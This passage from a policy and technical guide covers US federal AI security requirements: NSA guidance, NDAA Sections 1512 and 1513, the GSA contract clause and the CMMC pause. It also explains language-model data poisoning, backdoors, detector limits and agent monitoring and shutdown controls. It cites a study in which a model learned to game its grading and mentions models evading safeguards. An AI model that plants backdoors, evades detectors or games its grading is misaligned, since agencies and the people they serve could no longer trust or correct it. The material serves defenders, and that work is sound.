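*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that leading companies relied almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because their tests produce so much data. The benefits agency could more easily have employees review its assistant's replies. If the assistant wrote 400 replies a day and each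 took two minutes to check, reviewing all of them would take about 13 hours, less than a day's work for two employees.

Several practices involve management. Johnson reports that the agencies call for shutdown policies and want executives to learn about the relevant risks before deciding to pause or restart a project. Organizations should also work with independent outside auditors and set criteria for incident severity. But the agencies leave severity scores for future work, so two organizations could rate the same event very differently.

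### Does any of this bind an authorizing official?

NSA "strongly" encourages organizations to adopt the October practices but does not require them to, so an official may authorize a system that follows none of them. An official who ignored a published warning might have trouble defending the decision after an incident, which is a reason to read the guidance, but that risk does not make the guidance legally binding.

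Separately from the guidance, NSA's director can issue binding operational directives for national security systems, as CISA can for civilian agencies. President Biden gave the director this power in National Security Memorandum 8 in January 2022. Agencies must also follow CNSS instructions for national security systems, and Congress can impose duties by law. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a defense law with a subtitle on AI.

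SP 800-53 reflects this difference in SI-5 (security alerts, advisories and directives), which is in all three of NIST's baselines. An organization chooses which outside bodies to receive these from and passes them to the right people. It has to act only on the directives, either by implementing them or by telling the issuer how far it falls short. If the benefits agency names NSA as a source, an assessor could therefore ask whether the system owner received the agent sheet, but could not fail the agency under SI-5 for rejecting the sheet's advice.

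### Three recommendations as controls

An assessor can check a recommendation once an agency commits to it by writing it into the security plan, using it to fill in a blank in a control, or requiring it in a contract. NIST, NSA and CISA link the practices they recommend to outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework rather than to SP 800-53 controls, so a system owner has to match them to controls. The table does this for three of the recommendations.

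| Recommendation | Control | In the moderate baseline? | What the benefits agency could write | How an assessor could test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow network access only to listed addresses | SC-7(5) (deny by default) | Yes | The assistant may connect only to the model, the file search and the mail gateway | Try to reach an unlisted address from the assistant's server |
| Build a way to stop an agent quickly | IR-4(5) (automatic disabling of the system) | No | The software disables the assistant if it tries to write to anyone outside the current case | Trigger the condition in a test copy and time the shutdown |
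| Rehearse control incidents | IR-3 (incident response testing) | Yes | Staff rehearse an uninstructed disclosure every six months | Read the last report and ask staff what they changed |

Under SC-7(5), the agency chooses whether to apply the deny-by-default rule at the system's managed interfaces or to particular systems. If the agency applied it only at the outer firewall, the assistant might still reach every other server in the building. Naming the assistant in the rule would prevent that. The list of allowed connections would still include the mail gateway, however, so a permitted reply could leak a record.

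IR-4(5) lets an agency specify which violations trigger a shutdown. The benefits agency would have to add this enhancement to its plan, because no NIST baseline includes it. A stranger could then attack the service by sending emails designed to trigger the shutdown. The agency can probably accept this risk because it gave availability a low rating. A hospital that used an agent to route emergency calls might prefer to disable a single tool rather than the whole system.

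IR-3 has blanks where an agency fills in how often to test and which tests to use. An agency that already rehearses for ransomware could meet the control without considering an AI agent. Once the agency adds the new scenario to its list of tests, a ransomware drill alone no longer satisfies the control.

If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, the agency may not be able to implement some of these measures itself. It can put them in the contract under SA-4 (acquisition process), which is in every baseline and requires contracts to include security requirements. For example, the contract could require the vendor to report any control incident or near-miss involving the licensed model within 24 hours. It should include the October definitions, or the vendor might decide that an escape during testing was not an incident because no customer lost data.

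The division of work between vendors and their customers is still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarizes a May meeting of more than 400 participants and lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the subjects that need clarifying. NIST also plans to update SP 800-61, its incident response guide. Meanwhile, the benefits agency should settle in its contract who keeps the logs and who can shut the model down.

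## What do Congress and the White House require?

Congress has ordered the Defense Department to write a security policy for its AI systems and a security framework for the AI it buys. Either could make some voluntary guidance mandatory, but by early December 2026 the department appeared to have published neither. These laws do not cover civilian agencies, which have had a standard contract clause for language models since October 19. The clause mainly protects the data that agencies put into a model. None of these measures lists the controls an AI system needs before an official can authorize it.

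### Section 1512: a policy for the Defense Department

Both orders are in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. Section 1512 gave the secretary of defense 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity and its governance. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the policy must cover threats specific to AI, security throughout a system's life, industry-recognized frameworks, standards for testing and monitoring, and staff training.

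The act names seven threats: model serialization attacks, model tampering, data leakage, prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks and supply chain attacks. Serialization attacks hide harmful code in saved model files. A jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses a model's restrictions.

Data poisoning is not on the list, although the Congressional Research Service and the law firm WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* both include it when summarizing Section 1512. The omission probably matters little, because the list is not exhaustive and poisoning could count as model tampering or a supply chain attack. Evasion is also missing and is harder to fit under the named threats. Someone who paints a hospital roof to mislead the satellite labeling system has not touched the model or its suppliers, so the policy's writers would have to add evasion themselves.

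There are signs of progress on training. In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* that a senior official had given new details of the department's plans. Section 1515 of the same act separately requires AI content in the department's cybersecurity training.

Section 1512 also ordered a review of the department's current practices, with a report to the armed services committees by August 31, 2026. The report must identify gaps, assess commercial tools that protect models while they run, and recommend any new powers or resources the department needs. It must also assess the risks of unauthorized AI software, which the authorization process tends to miss because it covers only systems that someone submits. If an analyst pastes a draft site list into a public chatbot, for example, there is no security plan to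 check and no official has accepted the risk.

### Section 1513: a framework for contractors

Section 1513 requires the secretary to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI that the department acquires. The secretary must then make contractors follow it by amending the department's procurement rules (the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, or DFARS) or taking similar action. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) lists data poisoning, counterfeit parts, tampering, insider threats, and the theft of models or data, along with procedures for monitoring and reporting incidents.

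The framework covers an acquired AI system and everything involved in developing and deploying it, including source code, weights, algorithms, training data and the software used to evaluate its trustworthiness. It applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts them under a contract or other agreement with the department.

If the labeling office bought its model from one company and rented servers from another, both companies would be covered entities. The developer might have to protect its training images and test software even if it never delivered them to the office. The server company would have different duties, because the act directs the secretary to match requirements to each contractor's tasks as far as practicable.

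The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems, which attackers are likely to want most. Its strictest level requires contractors to provide protection similar to that of national security systems. A commercial developer could therefore face much more demanding requirements than it is used to.

However, the secretary must weigh the effects of slowing AI development and deployment against the benefit of reducing security risks. A contractor could cite this language to oppose, for example, independent testing of every fine-tuned version of a model. The department could reply that Congress wanted the strictest protection for the most capable systems. The act contains no formula for comparing delay with risk, so much will depend on the department's estimates.

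### Other sections that affect authorization

Section 1521 may affect authorizing officials more directly, although it is not specifically about AI. The Congressional Research Service says it sets mandatory timelines for these officials' work on cloud-hosted platforms, services and applications. Many language models run in the cloud, so an official may have less time to request the extra tests that an unfamiliar model needs.

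Section 1533 requires a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with standards for performance, testing and security. The framework is due in June 2027, according to WilmerHale. It may be more useful to officials than the Section 1512 policy if it specifies tests that models must pass.

Section 1532 bans the department from using AI from DeepSeek and certain other foreign sources, with waivers for purposes such as research. An official therefore cannot accept the risk of such a model through an ordinary ATO, however well the owner has implemented the controls. Section 6601 directs NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. NSA will share this guidance with agencies and companies.

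### What the department has delivered

The deadlines for the Section 1512 policy and report have passed, but neither document appears to be public. About three weeks before the August deadline, the Washington Examiner opinion article *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* noted that the department still had to send Congress the report.

The missing documents are only weak evidence that the department missed its deadlines. The report goes to congressional committees, and Section 1512 does not require the department to publish the policy, so the department may have issued it internally. But vendors cannot design products to meet a policy they have not seen. Until the department shares one, the CNSS baseline is still a program's firmest starting point. The department's tailoring guide for AI predates the act and is only guidance.

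The department does not appear to have published the Section 1513 framework either, but in this case it has not missed a deadline. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the act requires only a status update to Congress by June 16, 2026. The framework must contain its own timetable, so contractors will not have a schedule until the department writes one.

Even then, the law firm Greenberg Traurig estimates in *FY 2026 NDAA* that provisions requiring changes to acquisition regulations can take two to four years or longer. Counted from the act's passage, that would mean late 2027 to late 2029, or later. The department could reach some contractors sooner by writing requirements into individual contracts.

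### What the CMMC pause changes

Congress told the department to build the AI framework on existing programs where feasible, and named the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) as one of them. The department uses CMMC to check whether contractors protect sensitive government information. The program took almost six years to go from a provision in the fiscal year 2020 NDAA to final rules in autumn 2025.

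On July 13, 2026, the Defense Department, which now uses the name War Department, suspended the second phase of CMMC, in which independent assessors would have begun checking many contractors in November (War Department, 2026). Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, cited the burden on small businesses and a shortage of assessors. At the end of 2025, 92 approved organizations had 633 certified assessors, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. The department also told contracting officers to remove requirements for independent and government-led certification assessments from existing contracts, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) explains.

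Contractors still have to protect the information. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that the department would enforce NIST's SP 800-171, a set of security requirements for contractors, through self-assessments and selected government checks. More than 1,100 organizations and individuals responded to the department's request for comments, and Davies said over half supported the pause. Assessment companies asked how contractors would prove their compliance without their assessments.

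The pause may save contractors less than its supporters hope. *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by the security vendor Hive Systems, summarizes news reports about the department's internal analysis of 997 responses. Respondents often complained about the cost of software licenses, specialized systems and documentation. Contractors will still have to pay many of these costs because they come from meeting the requirements.

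In October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force reviewing the program had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. The options include a narrower restart of the second phase and credit for work contractors have done under other security frameworks. Hive Systems notes that these changes have not been approved.

The pause leaves Section 1513 in force but removes the most obvious way to check AI contractors independently. The department could put AI requirements into a separate DFARS rule and let vendors assess themselves, including how well they protect model weights that Congress wants guarded almost like a national security system.

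CMMC was never designed to check models, however. SP 800-171 protects the confidentiality of government information, while poisoning damages a model's integrity. A contractor could protect every sensitive document on its network and still deliver a model with a backdoor. Davies made a similar criticism about factories, saying that CMMC was all about data and did not help manufacturers make their production lines resilient. She wants continuous checks instead of occasional ones, which would suit models that developers frequently retrain. A redesigned program could therefore be a better basis for the AI framework, provided it covers integrity as well as confidentiality.

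### The GSA's contract clause

Civilian agencies buy much of their commercial software through contracts run by the General Services Administration (GSA). GSA's new AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, took effect on October 19, 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes as essentially a policy that applies until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts.

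The clause applies when the government buys a language model, chatbot, agent or similar product and government data goes into or comes out of the model. An early draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered contracts for AI capabilities in general. That draft would have covered the forgery checker, which classifies images and contains no language model, but the final clause does not.

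For the document assistant, the protected data would include the emails and case files that the model reads and the replies it writes. PubKGroup, a publisher on government contracts, reports that the June draft bans using government data to train models or for other commercial purposes. Will's account of the later changes does not mention GSA dropping this ban. The ban would stop a vendor from deliberately adding claimants' letters to the training data for its next public model.

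The final clause also lets cloud hosts, support staff and similar providers access the data only as needed to perform the contract. A contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

Contractors must also give notice within seven calendar days of a material change that makes the model's safeguards, performance or truthfulness materially worse. The benefits agency could repeat its tests with hostile emails when it receives such a notice. But if the vendor reports a change on the seventh day, an assistant that writes 400 replies a day could already have written 2,800 with the weaker model. The agency could ask for notice before any model update, so it does not have to rely on the vendor's view of what counts as worse.

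GSA may run automated assessments of the model for safety and other qualities, and an agency may suspend use of the model at any time. The terms that Will reports do not require the vendor to test it against prompt injection or to disclose the results. The agency would need to add that requirement itself.

### What contractors objected to

The main security objection was about how far down the supply chain the duties should go. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) warned in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the June draft would reach developers and service providers who might not be party to the main contract. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes models, argued that duties should depend on who handles the data rather than who wrote the model. GSA largely accepted this argument.

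| Issue | June draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|
| Subcontractors covered | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers, by role | Those that handle government data |
| Vetting of AI subcontractors | Due diligence | Best efforts |
| Suspension of the model | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Contractors' own internal use of AI | Covered if government data was involved, with exceptions | Generally not covered |

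The first and last changes favor contractors, while the middle two give the government more power. Narrowing the rule on subcontractors makes sense for confidentiality, because a company that never handles the data cannot leak it. It makes less sense for poisoning, because a backdoor in an open model's weights could affect every agency that uses a product built on it, even if the model's developer never sees a government record.

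Contractors had already won other concessions in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists protection for trade secrets and for material that contractors already owned, and a chance to fix problems before GSA ends a contract for cause. Several commenters also disliked the wording on "unbiased AI principles", and GSA removed most of it. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the Defense Department's own October memo on similar requirements.

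### Executive orders and the voluntary accord

Executive Order 14306, which President Trump signed in June 2025, has affected the control catalogue more directly than the new defense law, because it led to release 5.2.0. It also gave the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the director of national intelligence until November 1, 2025, to include AI vulnerabilities in their existing vulnerability management processes. This requirement supports reading RA-5, the scanning control, as covering models as well as ordinary software.

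A later order, 14409 of June 2, 2026, promotes the use of AI in cyber defense. According to the Washington Examiner article, it explicitly rejects a new licensing system for AI development. Like the CMMC pause and the cost-benefit language in Section 1513, this reflects concern about slowing companies down.

The "Super Intelligence" order of September 29, 2026, did not change the legal definition of AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), so agencies' duties stay the same. Several companies signed a voluntary accord with the president on the same day.

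Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before knowing exactly what the auditors will check.

An authorizing official could ask for the results of these audits as evidence about a vendor, but would learn little from them about how an agency had configured the model. For example, a good audit of the document assistant's vendor would not show whether the benefits agency had given the assistant access to too many files.

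### A Senate bill on large AI contractors

The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, would give the Defense Department more information about its largest AI suppliers. The secretary would have 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to other conditions. Vincent (2026) reported on the bill in October in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

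These companies would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to their weights and training, and any past cases of a model evading safeguards or acting unprompted. At least every 90 days, they would certify that the information was still accurate and complete. They would have 72 hours to report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report material vulnerabilities or worrying behavior by a model.

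This would fill a gap in current evidence, because authorizing officials can rarely see inside a developer's company. Those officials would benefit only if the department passed them the reports. The dollar threshold would exclude many small vendors, even if their models were used for sensitive work. The company that supplies the labeling office, for example, might have a $2 million contract and never have to report.

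The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors could reintroduce it or try to attach it to an annual defense bill, which is how Sections 1512 and 1513 became law.

### Requirements and deadlines

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Who is bound | What is required | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
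| NDAA Section 1512, policy | Defense Department | A department-wide AI security policy | June 16, 2026 | In force; no policy appears to be public |
| NDAA Section 1512, report | Defense Department | A report to Congress on current practices and gaps | August 31, 2026 | In force; no report appears to be public |
| NDAA Section 1513 | Defense Department, then its AI contractors | A security framework and procurement rules that apply it | None for the framework; status update due June 16, 2026 | In force; no framework appears to be public |
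| NDAA Section 1533 | Defense Department | A framework for assessing AI models | June 2027 | In force; not yet due |
| CMMC | Defense contractors with sensitive information | Self-assessment now; independent assessment under the second phase | The second phase was due in November 2026 | Second phase suspended; reforms under discussion |
| GSA clause | Contractors selling language models, and subcontractors that handle government data | Limits on data use and access, and notice of violations and harmful changes | Effective October 19, 2026 | In force as a class deviation; formal rulemaking to follow |
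| Executive Order 14306 | Defense, Homeland Security and intelligence leaders | AI vulnerabilities included in existing processes | November 1, 2025 | Deadline passed |
| September 2026 accord | No one legally; six companies agreed to the audit dates | Internal safety teams and outside auditors, then minimum standards | December 31, 2026, and January 31, 2027 | Voluntary; not yet due |
| Banks-Gillibrand bill | Defense Department and its largest AI contractors | Regular disclosures and incident reports | Rules within 180 days of passage | Proposed |

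## Can integrity and supply-chain controls stop poisoned data and tampered models?

Integrity and supply-chain controls can detect when someone swaps or alters a model after its maker releases it. They are much weaker against a backdoor that was already in the model at release, whether the maker planted it or it came from poisoned data. Attackers may need very little poisoned data to create a backdoor, and no existing test can show that a large model has none.

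### Where the poison gets in

Some poisoning makes a model worse overall, and ordinary testing can reveal it. Suppose someone mislabels part of the training data for the benefits agency's mail filter, and the filter's accuracy falls from 95% to 90%. A test on 2,000 letters that the agency kept out of training would show about 100 extra errors. The same kind of test will probably miss a backdoor. If one ordinary letter in a million contains the trigger, a test with 10,000 letters has about a 1% chance of including such a letter.

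Poisoned data can enter a model long before an agency buys it. Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, which attackers can edit. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to exploit web data. Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can change what an address leads to after the dataset's makers have looked at it. The researchers could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, this way for $60. The other attack targets sites such as Wikipedia, which dataset makers copy at intervals. An attacker can edit a page just before it is copied, so the edit needs to survive only briefly.

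Attackers can also poison training data through its labels. Companies often hire contractors to write or label fine-tuning examples, and a dishonest contractor could deliberately give wrong answers.

The document assistant was fine-tuned on letters from strangers and the replies employees wrote to them. Having employees write the replies makes poisoning harder but not impossible. For example, a group of claimants could put the same odd phrase into letters about strong cases, which staff would approve anyway. The model might then learn to link the phrase with approval.

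An attacker who can edit a model file directly doesn't need poisoned examples. The attacker could work for the developer or upload an altered copy of a popular model under a similar name.

### How little poison is enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack stays nearly constant as models and their training sets grow. Earlier research usually measured poison as a share of the training data, which implied that larger models would be harder to attack. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and generally gave the larger ones more data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training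 set. Each poisoned document had some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise. With 100, the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), so for the largest model their share of the training data was tiny:

250 × 1,680 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

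Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

An agency should not treat 250 as a safety threshold. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior to teach, and an attacker might need more examples to make an agent leak files. The researchers also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive companies' pre-release safety training. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in.

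### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

One way to check a suspicious batch of data is to train a model on that batch alone and see how the model behaves. This can miss a backdoor, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a fresh copy of the model trained only on them never answered in German.

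The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name, so training tends to link the German habit to the task. The clean examples contain the same task without the habit, which leaves the name as the better explanation. They express this in a simple model:

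L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

L is the share of the hidden behavior that appears when a prompt contains the trigger. There are nₚ poisoned and n꜀ clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. Training tends to keep a model close to its original behavior; a and c represent how strongly it does so for the task and the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises L to 0.76.

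The effect also appeared with harmful behavior. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming its grading under a special instruction. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers were misaligned when these examples made up the whole training set, compared with 15.7% when they made up only a fifth.

Clarke and colleagues used small models and built the poisoned data themselves. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean number lists with general instruction data removed the effect, so not every mixture is dangerous. The benefits agency should still test its model after training on the final mixture and give little weight to a supplier's assurance that a batch was harmless by itself. The researchers also suggest, but have not tested, removing features that identify a source, such as unusual templates, before mixing data.

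### Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

A hash is a short string that software computes from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. If the benefits agency records its model's hash on delivery, it can compute the hash again before each use to check whether the file has changed.

Hashes work for datasets too. If a dataset's makers publish a hash for each image, a developer will notice when an address leads to a different image. Hashes don't stop the attack on Wikipedia, because the copy already contains the malicious edit when its makers compute the hash.

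An attacker who controls a download site could replace both a model and its published hash. Model signing prevents this. The maker signs the hash with a private key, and the agency checks the signature with the matching public key, which it must obtain from a trustworthy source. Without the private key, the attacker cannot produce a valid signature for the altered file.

Ideally, an AI bill of materials gives the version and hash of each component, including the base model and the datasets. If researchers discover that a dataset was poisoned, an agency with these lists can quickly find the models that used it, provided the vendors listed it.

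The table shows how an agency could apply the main controls to models and data.

| Control | In the moderate baseline? | Use for models and data | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR-3 (supply chain controls and processes) | Yes | Vet developers, data suppliers and download sites | An honest supplier's poisoned data |
| SR-4 (provenance) | No | Record where weights and data came from and who changed them | Poison from a source with accurate records |
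| SR-11 (component authenticity) | Yes | Detect a fake copy of a well-known model | A backdoor in the genuine model |
| SI-7 (integrity checks) | Yes | Compare current hashes with recorded ones | Tampering before the agency recorded the hashes |
| CM-14 (signed components) | No | Refuse to install weights without an approved signature | A backdoor in a file that the maker signed |
| SI-10(5) (trusted input sources) | No | Accept training data only from listed sources and in approved formats | Poison from a listed source |
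| SA-11 (developer testing) | Yes | Require tests for accuracy and suspicious behavior | Triggers that the tests do not include |

CM-14 applies only to the components an organization names. If the benefits agency names applications and operating system updates but forgets the model, an administrator could install unsigned weights without violating CM-14.

Current AI guidance offers little help with these choices. NIST lists SR-4, SR-11, SI-7 and SI-10(5) as candidates for its predictive overlay but has not yet explained how to apply them to models. The Defense Department's guide leaves out SR-11 and SI-10(5). Neither document includes CM-14, the control that most directly requires signed models.

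### An authentic file can still have a backdoor

A valid signature shows that a file is the one its maker released, but not that the model behaves well. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a harmless example, Gaperon-8B, whose developers deliberately trained it to switch from English to French in response to a nine-token Latin phrase. If they signed the file, the signature would be valid and the phrase would still trigger the switch.

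A dishonest model maker can hide a backdoor that testers have no practical way of finding. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company could secretly sell a service that tells applicants which minor details to change, such as the last digits of the loan amount, to guarantee approval.

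One version of the attack works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, the same tool that protects model files. The company builds in a check that treats minor details of each application as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model changes its answer. The bank cannot find an application that triggers the backdoor, however many it tests, unless it can forge a signature. This proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure and that the bank can only query the model. Someone who could inspect the model itself might notice the check.

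Another version, which rests on narrower assumptions, stays hidden even from an expert with the weights and the training data. The company follows the normal training method and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses. The proofs cover two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer, and assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. They don't extend to today's large language models, but they rule out an efficient inspection method that works on every kind of model.

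Goldwasser and colleagues also consider ways to neutralize a backdoor without finding it. A buyer could supply the random numbers used in training and demand proof that the company followed the agreed method. This is expensive and doesn't suit a buyer who relies on the company to design the training. Adding noise to inputs can also help, but only if the buyer knows roughly how much the attacker will change them.

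Defenders have better prospects when an attacker can only poison labels. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a defender can reconstruct the rule behind such a backdoor. The attack works only if the training process can learn the rule from labeled examples, so a defender with as many examples can learn it by running the same process. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the proof.

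The defender needs full access to the model and a representative set of inputs, some that trigger the backdoor and some that don't. An agency that suspects nothing won't have these, so the result is more useful after an incident. It also doesn't cover backdoors that a vendor writes directly into the weights.

### How well does trigger search work?

The most extensive government work on detection is TrojAI, a program of the intelligence community's research agency, IARPA. Its research teams built detectors, and NIST helped test them on models with and without planted backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, is fast but loses accuracy on large models. Trigger inversion works backward from a model's behavior to find an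 input that causes it. It takes more computing power but was arguably the program's most successful approach.

Detectors that score well in testing may still miss less reliable backdoors. In one round with language models, the best detectors from four teams separated clean and poisoned models perfectly. The evaluators then tried them on 12 models whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time. Results varied, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. An unreliable backdoor may still be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger many times.

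Microsoft has since built a scanner that tries to extract fragments of the poisoned examples a model has memorized. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the same detection rate held elsewhere, a clean result would make a backdoor of this type about eight times less likely.

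The scanner is less suited to backdoors without a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic premise on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, and only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes that a trigger can also be several small strings spread across a conversation, or even the act of fine-tuning the model. The benefits agency fine-tunes its vendor's model, so it should scan and test the fine-tuned model as well as the original.

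A newer method, described in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), reads the trigger from the weights without running the model. It recovered part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, all in small models. But when training penalized the pattern the method looks for, the trigger no longer ranked first overall. Detectors, like the defenses against evasion, need testing against attackers who know how they work.

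An agency that finds a backdoor may be unable to remove it without harming the model's normal performance, a problem that Reese and colleagues report is still unsolved. They also found that models can develop similar weaknesses by accident, for instance by associating cows with grass.

### Curated data, held-out tests and rollback

For data it collects itself, the benefits agency has better options than searching for triggers. It could fine-tune only on letters from verified claimants and limit how many it uses from each person. It could also look for unusual phrases that appear in many letters with the same outcome. These steps would make the claimants' scheme harder, though a group willing to take the time could still spread its letters across many people.

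Held-out tests are most useful against poisoning that makes a model worse. The agency should have trusted staff label the test letters separately, because letters from the same poisoned pool as the training data may have the same wrong labels, which would make a damaged filter seem accurate. To look for backdoors, testers can add odd phrases, names or formatting to ordinary letters and check whether the answers change, but they will find only triggers similar to the ones they try.

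Rollback limits the harm once someone discovers a problem. The moderate baseline includes CM-2(3), which requires organizations to keep previous configurations. If the agency has kept the earlier weights and knows when the bad letters entered the training data, it can restore a version from before that date. Rollback won't help if the backdoor was already in the vendor's original model, because every later version may have inherited it.

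### When the agency cannot see the training data

What an agency can check depends on how it gets the model.

| How the agency gets the model | Training data | Weights | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains it from scratch | Can inspect and hash everything | Can hash, sign and scan | Can test |
| Downloads the weights | Sees what the developer publishes | Can check the signature and scan | Can test |
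| Rents a hosted model | Relies on the vendor's statements | Usually cannot check or scan | Can test by sending inputs |

TrojAI focused on finished models because buyers often cannot see the training data. However, its two main methods generally need the model's weights, so an agency that rents a hosted model has to ask the vendor to run them. Like the bank in the simpler version of the undetectable backdoor, the agency can query the model but not inspect it.

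The agency can still ask for evidence. The Defense Department wants a system's authorization package to include a model's source, training background, scan results and security test results. A civilian agency could request the same information under SA-9, which covers external services and is in every baseline. For a hosted model, most of this would be the vendor's own account. Specific answers, such as which trigger scanner the vendor used, which version of the model it scanned and which kinds of backdoor the scanner is known to miss, are more useful than general assurances.

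The agency should also ask the vendor to keep it on a fixed version of the model and let it test each new version before switching. The agency cannot verify the hash of a file on the vendor's servers, but it can send the same test letters every week and investigate unexpected changes in the output. This might reveal that the vendor had replaced the model, but not that the original had a backdoor.

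The remaining risk depends on what the model is allowed to do. If an employee must approve every payment decision, a hidden trigger could make the model produce a misleading draft but could not release money. The employee would need to check the claim against the original records, because a backdoored model could write a convincing explanation for the wrong answer.

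## Can a model leak the sensitive data it was trained on?

Yes, people who could only send prompts to a language model have recovered email addresses and long passages of books from its training data. A model that an agency fine-tunes on a few thousand letters may leak more than the vendor's original, because fine-tuning usually trains the model on a small set of records several times. Differential privacy limits these leaks with a mathematical guarantee, but it makes models less accurate. An agency can often avoid the problem by letting the model look up sensitive files instead of training on them.

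### Why encryption does not stop the leak

Suppose the benefits agency keeps its old letters on an encrypted disk that five people can open. The fine-tuning software has to decrypt the letters to train on them, and it adjusts the model's weights to make the model more likely to produce their wording, so some of the content can end up in the weights. The agency then lets 2,000 employees query the model.

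SC-28 (protection of stored information) still protects what is on the disk, and AC-3 (access enforcement) still confirms that each employee may use the assistant. Neither control checks whether a sentence in an answer came from a letter that the employee isn't allowed to read. The software can't work this out from the weights, because they don't record which letter changed which number. Encrypting the weights doesn't prevent this kind of leak either, because the server must decrypt them to answer a question.

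### Was this record in the training data?

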